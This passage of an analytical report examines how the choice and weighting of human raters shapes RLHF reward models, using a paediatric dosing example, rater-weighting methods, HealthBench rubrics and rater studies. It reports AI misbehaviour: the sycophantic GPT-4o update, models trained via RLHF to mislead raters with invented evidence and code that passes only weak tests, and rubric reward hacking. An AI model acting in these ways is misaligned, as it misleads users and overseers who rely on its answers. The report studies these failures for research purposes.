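All these methods depend on raters making different mistakes. Careless raters then disagree with one another as well as with the experts, and the experts stand out as consistent. But when lay raters all miss the same overdose in an answer and like its sympathetic opening, they agree with one another, and the expert looks like the careless rater.

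Suppose one expert and four lay raters judge many pairs like A and B, in which the warm answer always contains the wrong dose. Under the earlier figures, the majority picks the correct answer in only 25% of pairs. Each lay rater agrees with the majority 77% of the time, while the expert agrees with it 33% of the time. Step 3 therefore gives each lay vote a weight of 1.2 and the expert's vote a weight of −0.7.

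When the lay raters split two against two, their votes cancel out and the expert's negative weight decides the result. If the expert chose B, the method chooses A, overturning a correct majority. This recount reduces the share of correct verdicts from 25% to about 7%.

Simulations show the same weakness. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions labeled by one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a set of four-choice science questions, the model trained on all the labels without weighting got 45% right, and the one trained on labels from the Dawid-Skene method got 19%, which is worse than guessing. The model trained with *REALM* got 57%, partly because the unreliable annotators' errors were spread over three wrong options.

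When a question has only two options, annotators who get it wrong all choose the same answer, much as lay raters do in the paracetamol example. *REALM* still reached 65% accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physics when two annotators who were right only 10% of the time outnumbered one reliable annotator. The language model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before training, so its predictions tended to match the reliable annotator's answers. Accuracy fell to 54% with four unreliable annotators and to 44% with nine, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that already predicts the correct paediatric doses might likewise keep an expert minority from being overruled for a while, until enough contrary votes change its predictions.

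Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, explain why you can't tell from votes alone who is right. Their method gives each rater a trust value, which is negative for someone who consistently prefers the worse option. It predicts a rater's votes by multiplying the difference in reward between two options by that value. If you change the sign of every reward and every trust value, the predictions stay the same, so the votes fit equally well whether the experts are right or consistently wrong.

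Their method starts by treating all raters as equally reliable, so the larger group determines which reward it learns. In simulations, it learned the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who was consistently wrong, but never with one reliable rater and three who were consistently wrong. The simulated raters compared abstract sequences of behaviour rather than chatbot answers, and real lay raters, unlike the unreliable simulated ones, are right about many things.

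### Questions with known answers

A developer can break this symmetry by including questions whose answers it already knows. Coyne lists agreement with such "gold label" answers and agreement between raters as two ways to check that judgments are valid. For paracetamol, a pharmacist could prepare pairs in which only one dose is correct, and the developer could score each rater on those.

The test should include pairs in which the correct answer is the warm one. Otherwise the lay raters would score only 26%, and a weighting formula would conclude that they prefer wrong doses, when in fact they prefer kindness. Suppose the warm answer is correct in half of the pairs and everything else stays the same. The two ways of estimating reliability then give opposite rankings:

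| Rater | Agrees with the majority of the five | Correct on questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 81% | 55% |
| Expert | 64% | 93% |

The method would give the expert's vote about 40% of the weight of one lay vote if it used agreement, but about 14 times the weight if it used known answers, enough to outvote all four lay raters. A test of 20 questions would be long enough, because the expert would average about 19 correct answers and a lay rater about 11, a difference too large to arise often by chance.

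The resulting weights should apply only to the subject tested. In one version of *REALM*, Ghiasvand and colleagues allow for this by estimating a separate reliability for each person on each task. Even within a subject, a single weight can mislead if a rater is good at spotting wrong doses but poor at judging when a child needs a doctor.

A test can also be wrong. If the experts who write its answers share a mistaken belief, raters who hold the same belief will score higher. And when qualified people disagree because their values differ, as the psychiatrists did about disclaimers, a test would only measure how closely each rater's values match the test writer's.

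## What happened when the raters were changed

In the paracetamol example, a modest rise in the experts' share of the pool made the trained model much more likely to give the correct dose, but that result came from a formula and invented votes. To measure the real effect, a researcher would train one copy of a model on lay raters' votes and another on domain experts' votes about the same answers, then count each copy's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have done this. The evidence for paying experts to rate answers is therefore indirect, and comes from studies that changed the raters in some other way or compared raters without training separate models.

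The MultiPref dataset already contains the data for a direct test. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly raters prefer an answer, two of the four votes on each pair of answers come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two come from crowd workers. Raters also recorded which answer was more truthful. A researcher could train one reward model on the expert votes and another on the crowd votes, using the same answers and the same number of votes for each. The test would need an independent answer key, because the dataset's usual benchmark is the majority of all four votes, and half of those votes come from crowd workers. Studies have used MultiPref for other purposes. For example, Cao and colleagues trained models on it but weighted raters by estimated reliability, not expertise.

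Two mental health projects trained models on feedback from different kinds of raters. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a survey in which 335 people who had experienced mental health disorders ranked qualities such as empathy and respect for the patient's autonomy. The researchers then used DPO to train a model on those priorities. For *Eeyore* (2025), ten mental health professionals and senior psychology students chose which of two replies sounded more like a depressed person, and the final round of DPO used 250 of their judgments. The results can't be compared because the first project built a therapist and the second a simulated patient.

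Gehrmann argues that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best labels can improve them. If he is right, more lay votes would add little on questions with a checkable answer. He bases his argument on other researchers' results, not on a comparison of models trained on different raters' labels.

### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to the missing one. The researchers collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained copies of seven models on the ratings of different demographic groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They didn't recruit raters for their professional training, so the experiment tests whether changing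 the raters changes the model, but not whether experts improve it.

The answers responded to prompts about gender and came from a small model without safety training, so that participants would see some offensive replies. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale. That produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. The groups differed in several ways:

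- Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware and 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than the rating itself. If half of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

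For each comparison, the researchers took an equal number of ratings from both groups and trained separate models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers. These are the average differences across the seven models:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
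| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The paper describes these gaps as about 3 to 5 percentage points. Their size relative to the total effect of training depends on the quality being rated. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, so the gap between women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of the total effect. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the political gap is more than half of the total effect.

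Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have reinforced such answers as good enough. An AI judge with a stricter standard would then give those models lower scores, while one that shared these groups' standard might have scored them higher. The results therefore don't show that liberals or White people train more emotionally aware models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its 15% disagreement rate is several times the size of the gaps in the table, though its errors would distort those gaps only if they favored one group's style.

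The differences between models trained on different groups' ratings didn't clearly extend to qualities the groups hadn't rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.860), and models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings didn't differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.500 for political groups and 0.880 for ethnic groups). But training did affect qualities that hadn't been rated. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did.

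If the same pattern held for experts, training on paediatricians' accuracy ratings could correct the model's doses without making it as curt as answer B. Training on preference comparisons seems less likely to do this, because each vote combines the rater's opinions of the dose and the tone.

Ali and colleagues' groups also differed in how they judged text that all of them could understand. A lay rater and a paediatrician differ mainly in whether they notice the wrong dose, so the gap between their votes can be much wider than the one between 50% and 45% in the toxicity example. Expert votes might therefore change a medical model more than any of these groups' votes changed their models, but the experiment can't confirm this.

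### Keeping or discarding disagreement

How the researchers combined the ratings made more difference to toxicity than whose ratings they used. Participants gave the same answer different ratings about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity data, each with a different way of handling this:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
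| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, and that developers lose some of that information when they treat disagreement as noise.

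Part of the difference could come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training examples. Requiring full agreement leaves about 15% of the 1,761 answers, or roughly 260, which might be too few to teach a model much, even if they are good examples.

Comparing the average with the majority is fairer, because both reduce several ratings to one and so hide disagreement. The average did better, perhaps because it partly reflects how strongly a minority objects. If two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Similarly, a paediatrician who gave answer A the worst possible score would lower its average even if two lay raters liked it, but would not change the majority verdict.

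The rating scale may have mattered for a similar reason. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version of the same ratings and 0.198 with a yes-or-no version. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so having less data might again explain part of the difference.

The training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers combined the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which has the model write several answers and learn from how their scores compare, lowered it by only 0.020. The difference between the algorithms is about four times the difference between women's and men's ratings. A developer who changed the raters and the algorithm at the same time could easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

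These comparisons of rating scales and ways to combine ratings measured only the models' toxicity. A model can become less toxic by becoming less informative, so the results don't show that keeping every rating produces a better model overall.

### Trained annotators and the public

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared trained raters with members of the public, but didn't train separate models on each group's votes. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could choose either answer or call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

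Which group a developer hires may matter even though the two groups rarely preferred opposite answers. We would also expect a tie from people who missed the only important difference between two answers. If the public called a tie whenever they overlooked an error, a developer who dropped ties would lose the comparisons that could have taught the model to avoid it. This is only one possible explanation, since Yan and colleagues don't break the ties down by cause.

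The main text calls the trained raters domain experts, but the appendix describes them as highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of annotation training. They had practice comparing answers but may not have had professional knowledge of the subjects. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of training raters than about the effects of hiring specialists such as physicians or mathematicians.

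An AI judge, based mainly on GPT-4, rated 85 pairs, which the team had picked mostly from those that divided the two human groups. It agreed with the trained raters 64% of the time and with the public 44% of the time. Where the two groups disagreed, the AI was usually closer to the trained raters. The main text also compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, which makes the AI look less reliable than the public, but the AI's figure comes from harder pairs.

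### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer can also change the pool of raters by removing some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and this flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. One person had given 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, a second dataset, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

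These were extreme cases, but ordinary raters also contradicted themselves. The researchers compared each person's ratings of very similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%.

Removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdicts because those raters tended to see less harm. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering for consistency therefore also makes the pool of raters stricter. A model trained on the remaining ratings might refuse more requests, even if the developer only meant to remove careless work.

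Consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the limits of the scale might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers would have to ask people similar questions more than once to find it.

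### Whose opinions reward models favor

If the choice of raters affects a reward model, it might leave traces in the finished model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for them in seven reward models that anyone can download. She gave each model multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and recorded the reward for every option. She converted the rewards into a distribution of opinions with the formula

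P(option) = exp(reward of that option) / sum of exp(reward) over all options

and then measured how close this was to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. In a similar test with PRISM, the closest model scored 0.930 and the furthest 0.732, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between them. Across the seven models, the best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and much less consistent for education (0.42), the category closest to expertise.

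A similar order in all seven models suggests a shared cause, but that cause may not be the raters. The models might have learned the same opinions from the text they were trained on before anyone rated their answers, or from overlapping preference data. Three of the seven come from the same organization.

The method could also contribute. If two options have rewards of 0.2 and 0, the formula gives them 55% and 45%. If the rewards are 4 and 0, it gives them 98% and 2%, although the same option scores higher in both cases. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will therefore produce nearly even percentages, and will match whichever groups are most evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even if their preferences had little in common.

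Elle also tried adding instructions to make the reward models favor a particular group's views, but found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. If that result holds more generally, instructions alone won't make a reward model judge like a paediatrician.

### When OpenAI followed its users' votes

The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company gives users' votes more influence. It was not an experiment, and the experts were OpenAI's own model designers rather than specialists in the subjects people asked about.

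ChatGPT is trained with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but 3 points higher with users. If the users' signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward when

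3w > 1 − w

which is true for any w above 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a minority signal can decide the result if it favors one answer strongly enough.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the new model's behavior:

- Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like it.
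- Some of the designers who spent time talking to the model said that its behavior felt slightly off. Others were more worried about changes in its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the designers.

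The designers' judgment was better than the users' votes in this case, but we can't infer from one case how often that happens. OpenAI has explained this launch in detail because it went badly. Designers may also have had vague doubts about updates that turned out fine, and nobody would have publicly explained those. User feedback was still useful, since it helped reveal the problem over the weekend.

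How long a company tracks approval may matter as much as whose approval it tracks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while the company was withdrawing the update, attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy praise in one conversation and regret relying on it a month later. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in its feedback and let users choose between several default personalities.

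OpenAI's second post announced that problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception could now block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. These changes gave the designers' impressions more influence over which models reach the public. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would replace users' votes with experts' votes in training.

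### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters' judgments can become less reliable even when a developer keeps the same kind of raters, because training changes the answers they see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The models were small and based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder.

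The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' errors before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before and after RLHF |
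|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points higher |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first version of the reading task, the raters did worse than chance. They reported that the trained model picked out or invented evidence for its wrong answers. In the programming task, the trained model wrote less readable programs that passed the students' simple tests but failed on harder cases.

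The students had relevant training and could run the code, yet their error rate rose by about as much as the lay readers' did in the first version of the reading task. This suggests that some expertise doesn't protect raters enough if the reward covers only the faults they usually check for. However, there were only ten students, and a professional programmer given an afternoon would probably have caught more errors.

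Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story, which usually wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. As a result, the model could learn only to argue persuasively.

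When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with full stories, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, so they tested the new setup with the shortened stories too. Accuracy was considerably lower, but it didn't decline during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore probably wasn't the only cause of the original decline. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

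The original study's first author replied that cutting long texts is common in this kind of training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary RLHF.

The original setup resembles a realistic situation in which lay raters don't know how to work out a child's dose. The reward model never saw the story, so, like those raters, it could reward only what sounded right. If most raters in a pool can't check the dose, training could produce a more persuasive version of answer A, with an invented guideline to support its 300 milligrams. Neither the original study nor the repeat tested a medical model, so how often this would happen is unknown.

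## Whose judgments should count, and for which questions

If most raters can't tell whether a drug dose is right for a child, a developer could ask only physicians that question. But medical training gives physicians no special authority to decide how comforting an answer should be, or what a company should let its chatbot say. Coyne argues that a developer must decide what raters' judgments are for before it can choose raters well or combine their votes sensibly.

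### Three roles for a rater

Raters may stand in for the designers, judging answers as the designers would if they had time. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their choice gives the developer a reason to change the model because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees and there is no correct answer.

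Each role calls for different methods:

| Role | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A majority is usually enough |
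| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who read opinion well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to write this? | Neither of these checks | Depends on what is fair, starting from majority rule |

Agreement among raters is a poor check for the questions in the last two rows, because the public may be divided and raters who all agreed would then misrepresent it. For factual questions, the argument for taking the majority's answer is Condorcet's, but it is also weak when most raters make the same mistake. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' own answers as a sign of extension. But a pharmacist's answer key for paracetamol doses reflects pharmacology rather than the company's preferences, so it is a suitable test for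 raters who give evidence.

A single crowd worker has no authority over a developer. Coyne thinks a group can gain that authority if it represents the wider population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions, and compares such a group to a small legislature.

### The roles in published projects

In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing raters, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classes this approach as extension.

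The same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't remove people for disagreeing, because they hoped many independent judgments would make up for less checking. Coyne classes these workers' judgments as evidence, along with those from a DeepMind project that asked raters whether answers broke rules such as a ban on financial advice. The DeepMind case is debatable. Whether an answer breaks a rule may be a fact, but DeepMind wrote the rules, so its raters were also extending its judgment.

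Some of these roles conflict. A developer can't give raters independent authority while choosing them for their agreement with the company and overruling them when they differ. Using raters as an extension of the company also usually conflicts with using them as evidence, unless the company simply wants them to find the truth. A rater who thinks the company is wrong about what is harmful can't follow both the company's standard and their own judgment. Evidence and authority can go together. For example, people may respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

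Vague instructions can unintentionally lead raters to take on different roles. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might have applied company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little. A company can also mislead the public by presenting its raters as independent while keeping control, which makes it seem to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is still its own.

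### Splitting the vote on the two answers

Coyne's main advice is to split rating into separate questions and choose the raters, instructions and method of combining votes to suit each one. People who can give evidence about medication doses would judge answers about them. A representative group would decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The designers would decide its style, because the chatbot is their product and no tone is objectively correct.

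For the feverish toddler, physicians would judge the dose, and the company would decide whether its chatbot may give doses at all. Tone is harder to assign, but parents seem better placed than the company to judge whether A's sympathetic opening calms a frightened parent or hides the instructions. The 2026 study *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* divided the work similarly. Physicians rated medical answers for accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehension and emotional tone.

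The invented figures used earlier for a mixed pool show what could be gained by having physicians judge only the dose and lay raters only the tone. Nine in ten physicians notice the overdose in A and value A 4 points less because of it. If physicians judge only the dose, and those who miss the error choose at random, B gets about 93% of their votes, which corresponds to a lead of 2.65 points. Lay raters judging only tone put A ahead by 1.5 points. Adding the two scores puts B ahead by 1.15 points, compared with 0.34 when experts and lay raters each cast half the votes on the whole answer. An answer with B's dose and A's manner would score well on both.

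But if the developer counted tone twice, A would win by 0.35 points. In an ordinary vote, each rater also chooses a weighting, but doesn't state it. Splitting the vote makes the weighting visible, and someone then has to choose it. Coyne replies that the same framework applies to this choice, since designers, experts or representatives could each set the weights. Separate ratings also cost more to collect and train on.

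### Experts, the public, the people affected and the company

Experts' judgments should count most where an answer can be wrong, because no method of combining votes can reveal an error that nobody noticed. But a physician's training teaches much more about what is likely to happen to a patient than about which outcomes the patient should prefer.

Physicians may also compare a chatbot with the wrong alternative. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of type 2 diabetes, found that patients compared AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with good clinical care. One physician was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to the clinic but would not accept AI telling a patient to change an insulin dose. The two groups rated different things, so the study compares their outlooks, not their judgments of the same answers. For someone who can't reach a doctor, the patients'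 comparison may be more useful, provided that any dose the AI recommends is correct.

The public has a claim to a say because it has to live with what chatbots do. Coyne warns that leaving the decisions to designers gives an arbitrary few power over many people. But a majority can also ignore minorities. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF for fitting the average preference and treating differences between people as noise. They suggest that when a question has several reasonable answers, a model could present them all. They acknowledge that someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and that relying on experts for this may be hard to scale.

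The public's judgment also depends on which people are asked. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for uses such as legal advice, teaching and nutrition. The answers varied with gender, employment, education and knowledge of AI, so a developer who recruits an unrepresentative group could get a different verdict from the wider public's.

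People whom a decision affects directly may know things that others can't guess. The most relevant evidence comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which asked people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should decide claims for welfare benefits. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants' answers averaged almost 6 points lower than other people's.

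Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. In the British study, the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were only 0.9 points off, which could be chance. Non-claimants didn't guess detectably better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits.

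These gaps are small, and a third experiment complicates the explanation. When 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. They also gave slightly less weight to accuracy, so the difference isn't simply that they mind wrongful rejections more. Each group was off by about 8 percentage points when guessing how much accuracy mattered to the other. Dong and colleagues therefore give a good reason to ask claimants directly, but weaker evidence that claimants understand everyone else.

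It can be hard to say who is most affected. In the fever example it is the toddler, who can't judge the answer. The parents come next, but other patients are affected too if the emergency department fills with children who could have stayed at home. Having a sick child also doesn't help a parent spot a wrong dose.

The company's best argument is that someone has to answer for the result. If raters only apply the company's judgment, it clearly remains responsible, but if they have independent authority, it could blame them. Coyne also thinks a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product speaks. But being accountable doesn't make a company's choices good, particularly if outsiders can't see how it made them. For example, OpenAI was fully responsible for GPT-4o and still launched a sycophantic version of it.

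### Values inside medical questions

Developers can easily leave the dose question to physicians because it has a correct answer. If the parent asks instead whether the toddler should go to hospital, a physician can estimate the chance of a serious infection, but a recommendation also depends on how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to avoid missing one. The Swedish survey found that physicians and the public set different standards for missed emergencies, so if a developer sends the whole question to physicians, the model learns their values along with their knowledge.

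The welfare surveys involve the same kind of trade-off. For each week saved, Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and British participants accepted 5 points more. No one could determine which figure is right just from knowing how the benefits system works. The surveys also offered different ranges of speed and error, so answers about such values may depend as much on how researchers ask as on whom they ask.

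A developer could split the hospital question again, asking physicians to estimate the chance of a serious infection and parents or the public to say how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary visit. Under the referral rule given earlier, a 2% chance justifies sending the patient to hospital if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The separation is incomplete because physicians still make a value judgment when they decide which infections count as serious. Comparing the two errors is also difficult, since many people refuse to accept any misses.

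*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives some idea of how often the two kinds of question overlap. It scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, against physicians' criteria from OpenAI's HealthBench test. For one analysis, the researchers removed the criteria about when to seek care. This left no criteria for accuracy or completeness in 247 of about 3,460 cases (7%), because all such criteria in those cases were about seeking care. The researchers identified the removed criteria by searching for keywords such as "see a doctor", so the count is approximate.

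### Routing questions to specialists

The simplest way to give experts more influence is to send them the questions they know about. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) did this in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan. Five specialists each revised a set of patient conversations and the scoring criteria for them. Half of each set came from the specialist's own field, and the other half was about general health. Two other physicians then reviewed each case.

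Specialists' time is expensive, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft the changes. The specialists accepted its version of 80.7% of the criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch. The reviewers, who couldn't see which text came from the AI, both approved 93.6% of the criteria. These results are encouraging, but people may accept a draft they wouldn't have written themselves, and the reviewers were also judging finished text rather than writing their own.

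Even with routing, someone has to decide which expert gets which question. In this project GPT-5.5 sorted the conversations by specialty, and the researchers chose the list of specialties. Many questions don't fit one subject. For example, whether a mother may give her son medicine against his father's wishes is both a medical and a legal question. Routing by subject also sends the whole answer to one kind of rater, so a paediatrician who receives the paracetamol question will judge the answer's tone as well as the dose, unless the developer assigns those judgments to different raters.

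### Rubrics written by physicians

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 then checks each answer against them. As Borgohain and Mariathas note, a criterion can be worth anything from −10 to +10 points. The score is

score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) / (total positive points available)

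*OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of the rubric for someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise seeking help should symptoms such as numbness develop. If these were the only criteria, two possible answers would score as follows:

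| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Posture advice and fewer texts, but no warning | 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 | 67% |
| Posture advice and the warning, but nothing about texts | 9 | 60% |

The answer without the warning ranks higher because good points can compensate for a dangerous omission. That may be reasonable for a sore neck, but the same scoring method applies to emergencies. A developer could instead disqualify answers with certain omissions, though that is also a judgment about how much those omissions matter.

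*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting some criteria more than others. *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, at least states its priorities, deliberately making penalties for safety failures asymmetric and setting points by clinical severity. But "severity" combines the chance of harm with how bad the harm would be, so these points also contain a value judgment.

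Researchers first used rubrics to test models and now also train on them. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses HealthBench's criteria and points as the starting rubrics for its training. *RubricsTree* (2026) takes its training examples from the part of HealthBench where physicians strongly agreed, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. This gives the model a clearer signal but leaves out the subjects on which experts disagree. *ClinAlign* (2026) has GPT-5.1 write training answers explicitly aimed at getting the highest HealthBench score.

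Researchers sometimes choose the weights themselves. One version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A model trained this way is rewarded slightly less for avoiding a pitfall than for meeting an essential criterion.

Training on a rubric can also reward answers that meet the criteria without being better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same patterns with HealthBench as with its own rubrics, but they were weaker. A larger share of HealthBench's criteria cover things an answer should avoid (22.5%, compared with 8.6%), which may make it harder to raise a score just by adding material.

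Criteria written by physicians can also be flawed. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a related test that uses clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. An AI judge flagged 29.6% of the test's criteria for bundling several requirements and 65.4% for being rigid or misaligned. The share flagged for bundling depended strongly on which AI was the judge, so the exact figures are uncertain. An answer that meets most of a bundled criterion's requirements may get the same credit as one that meets none.

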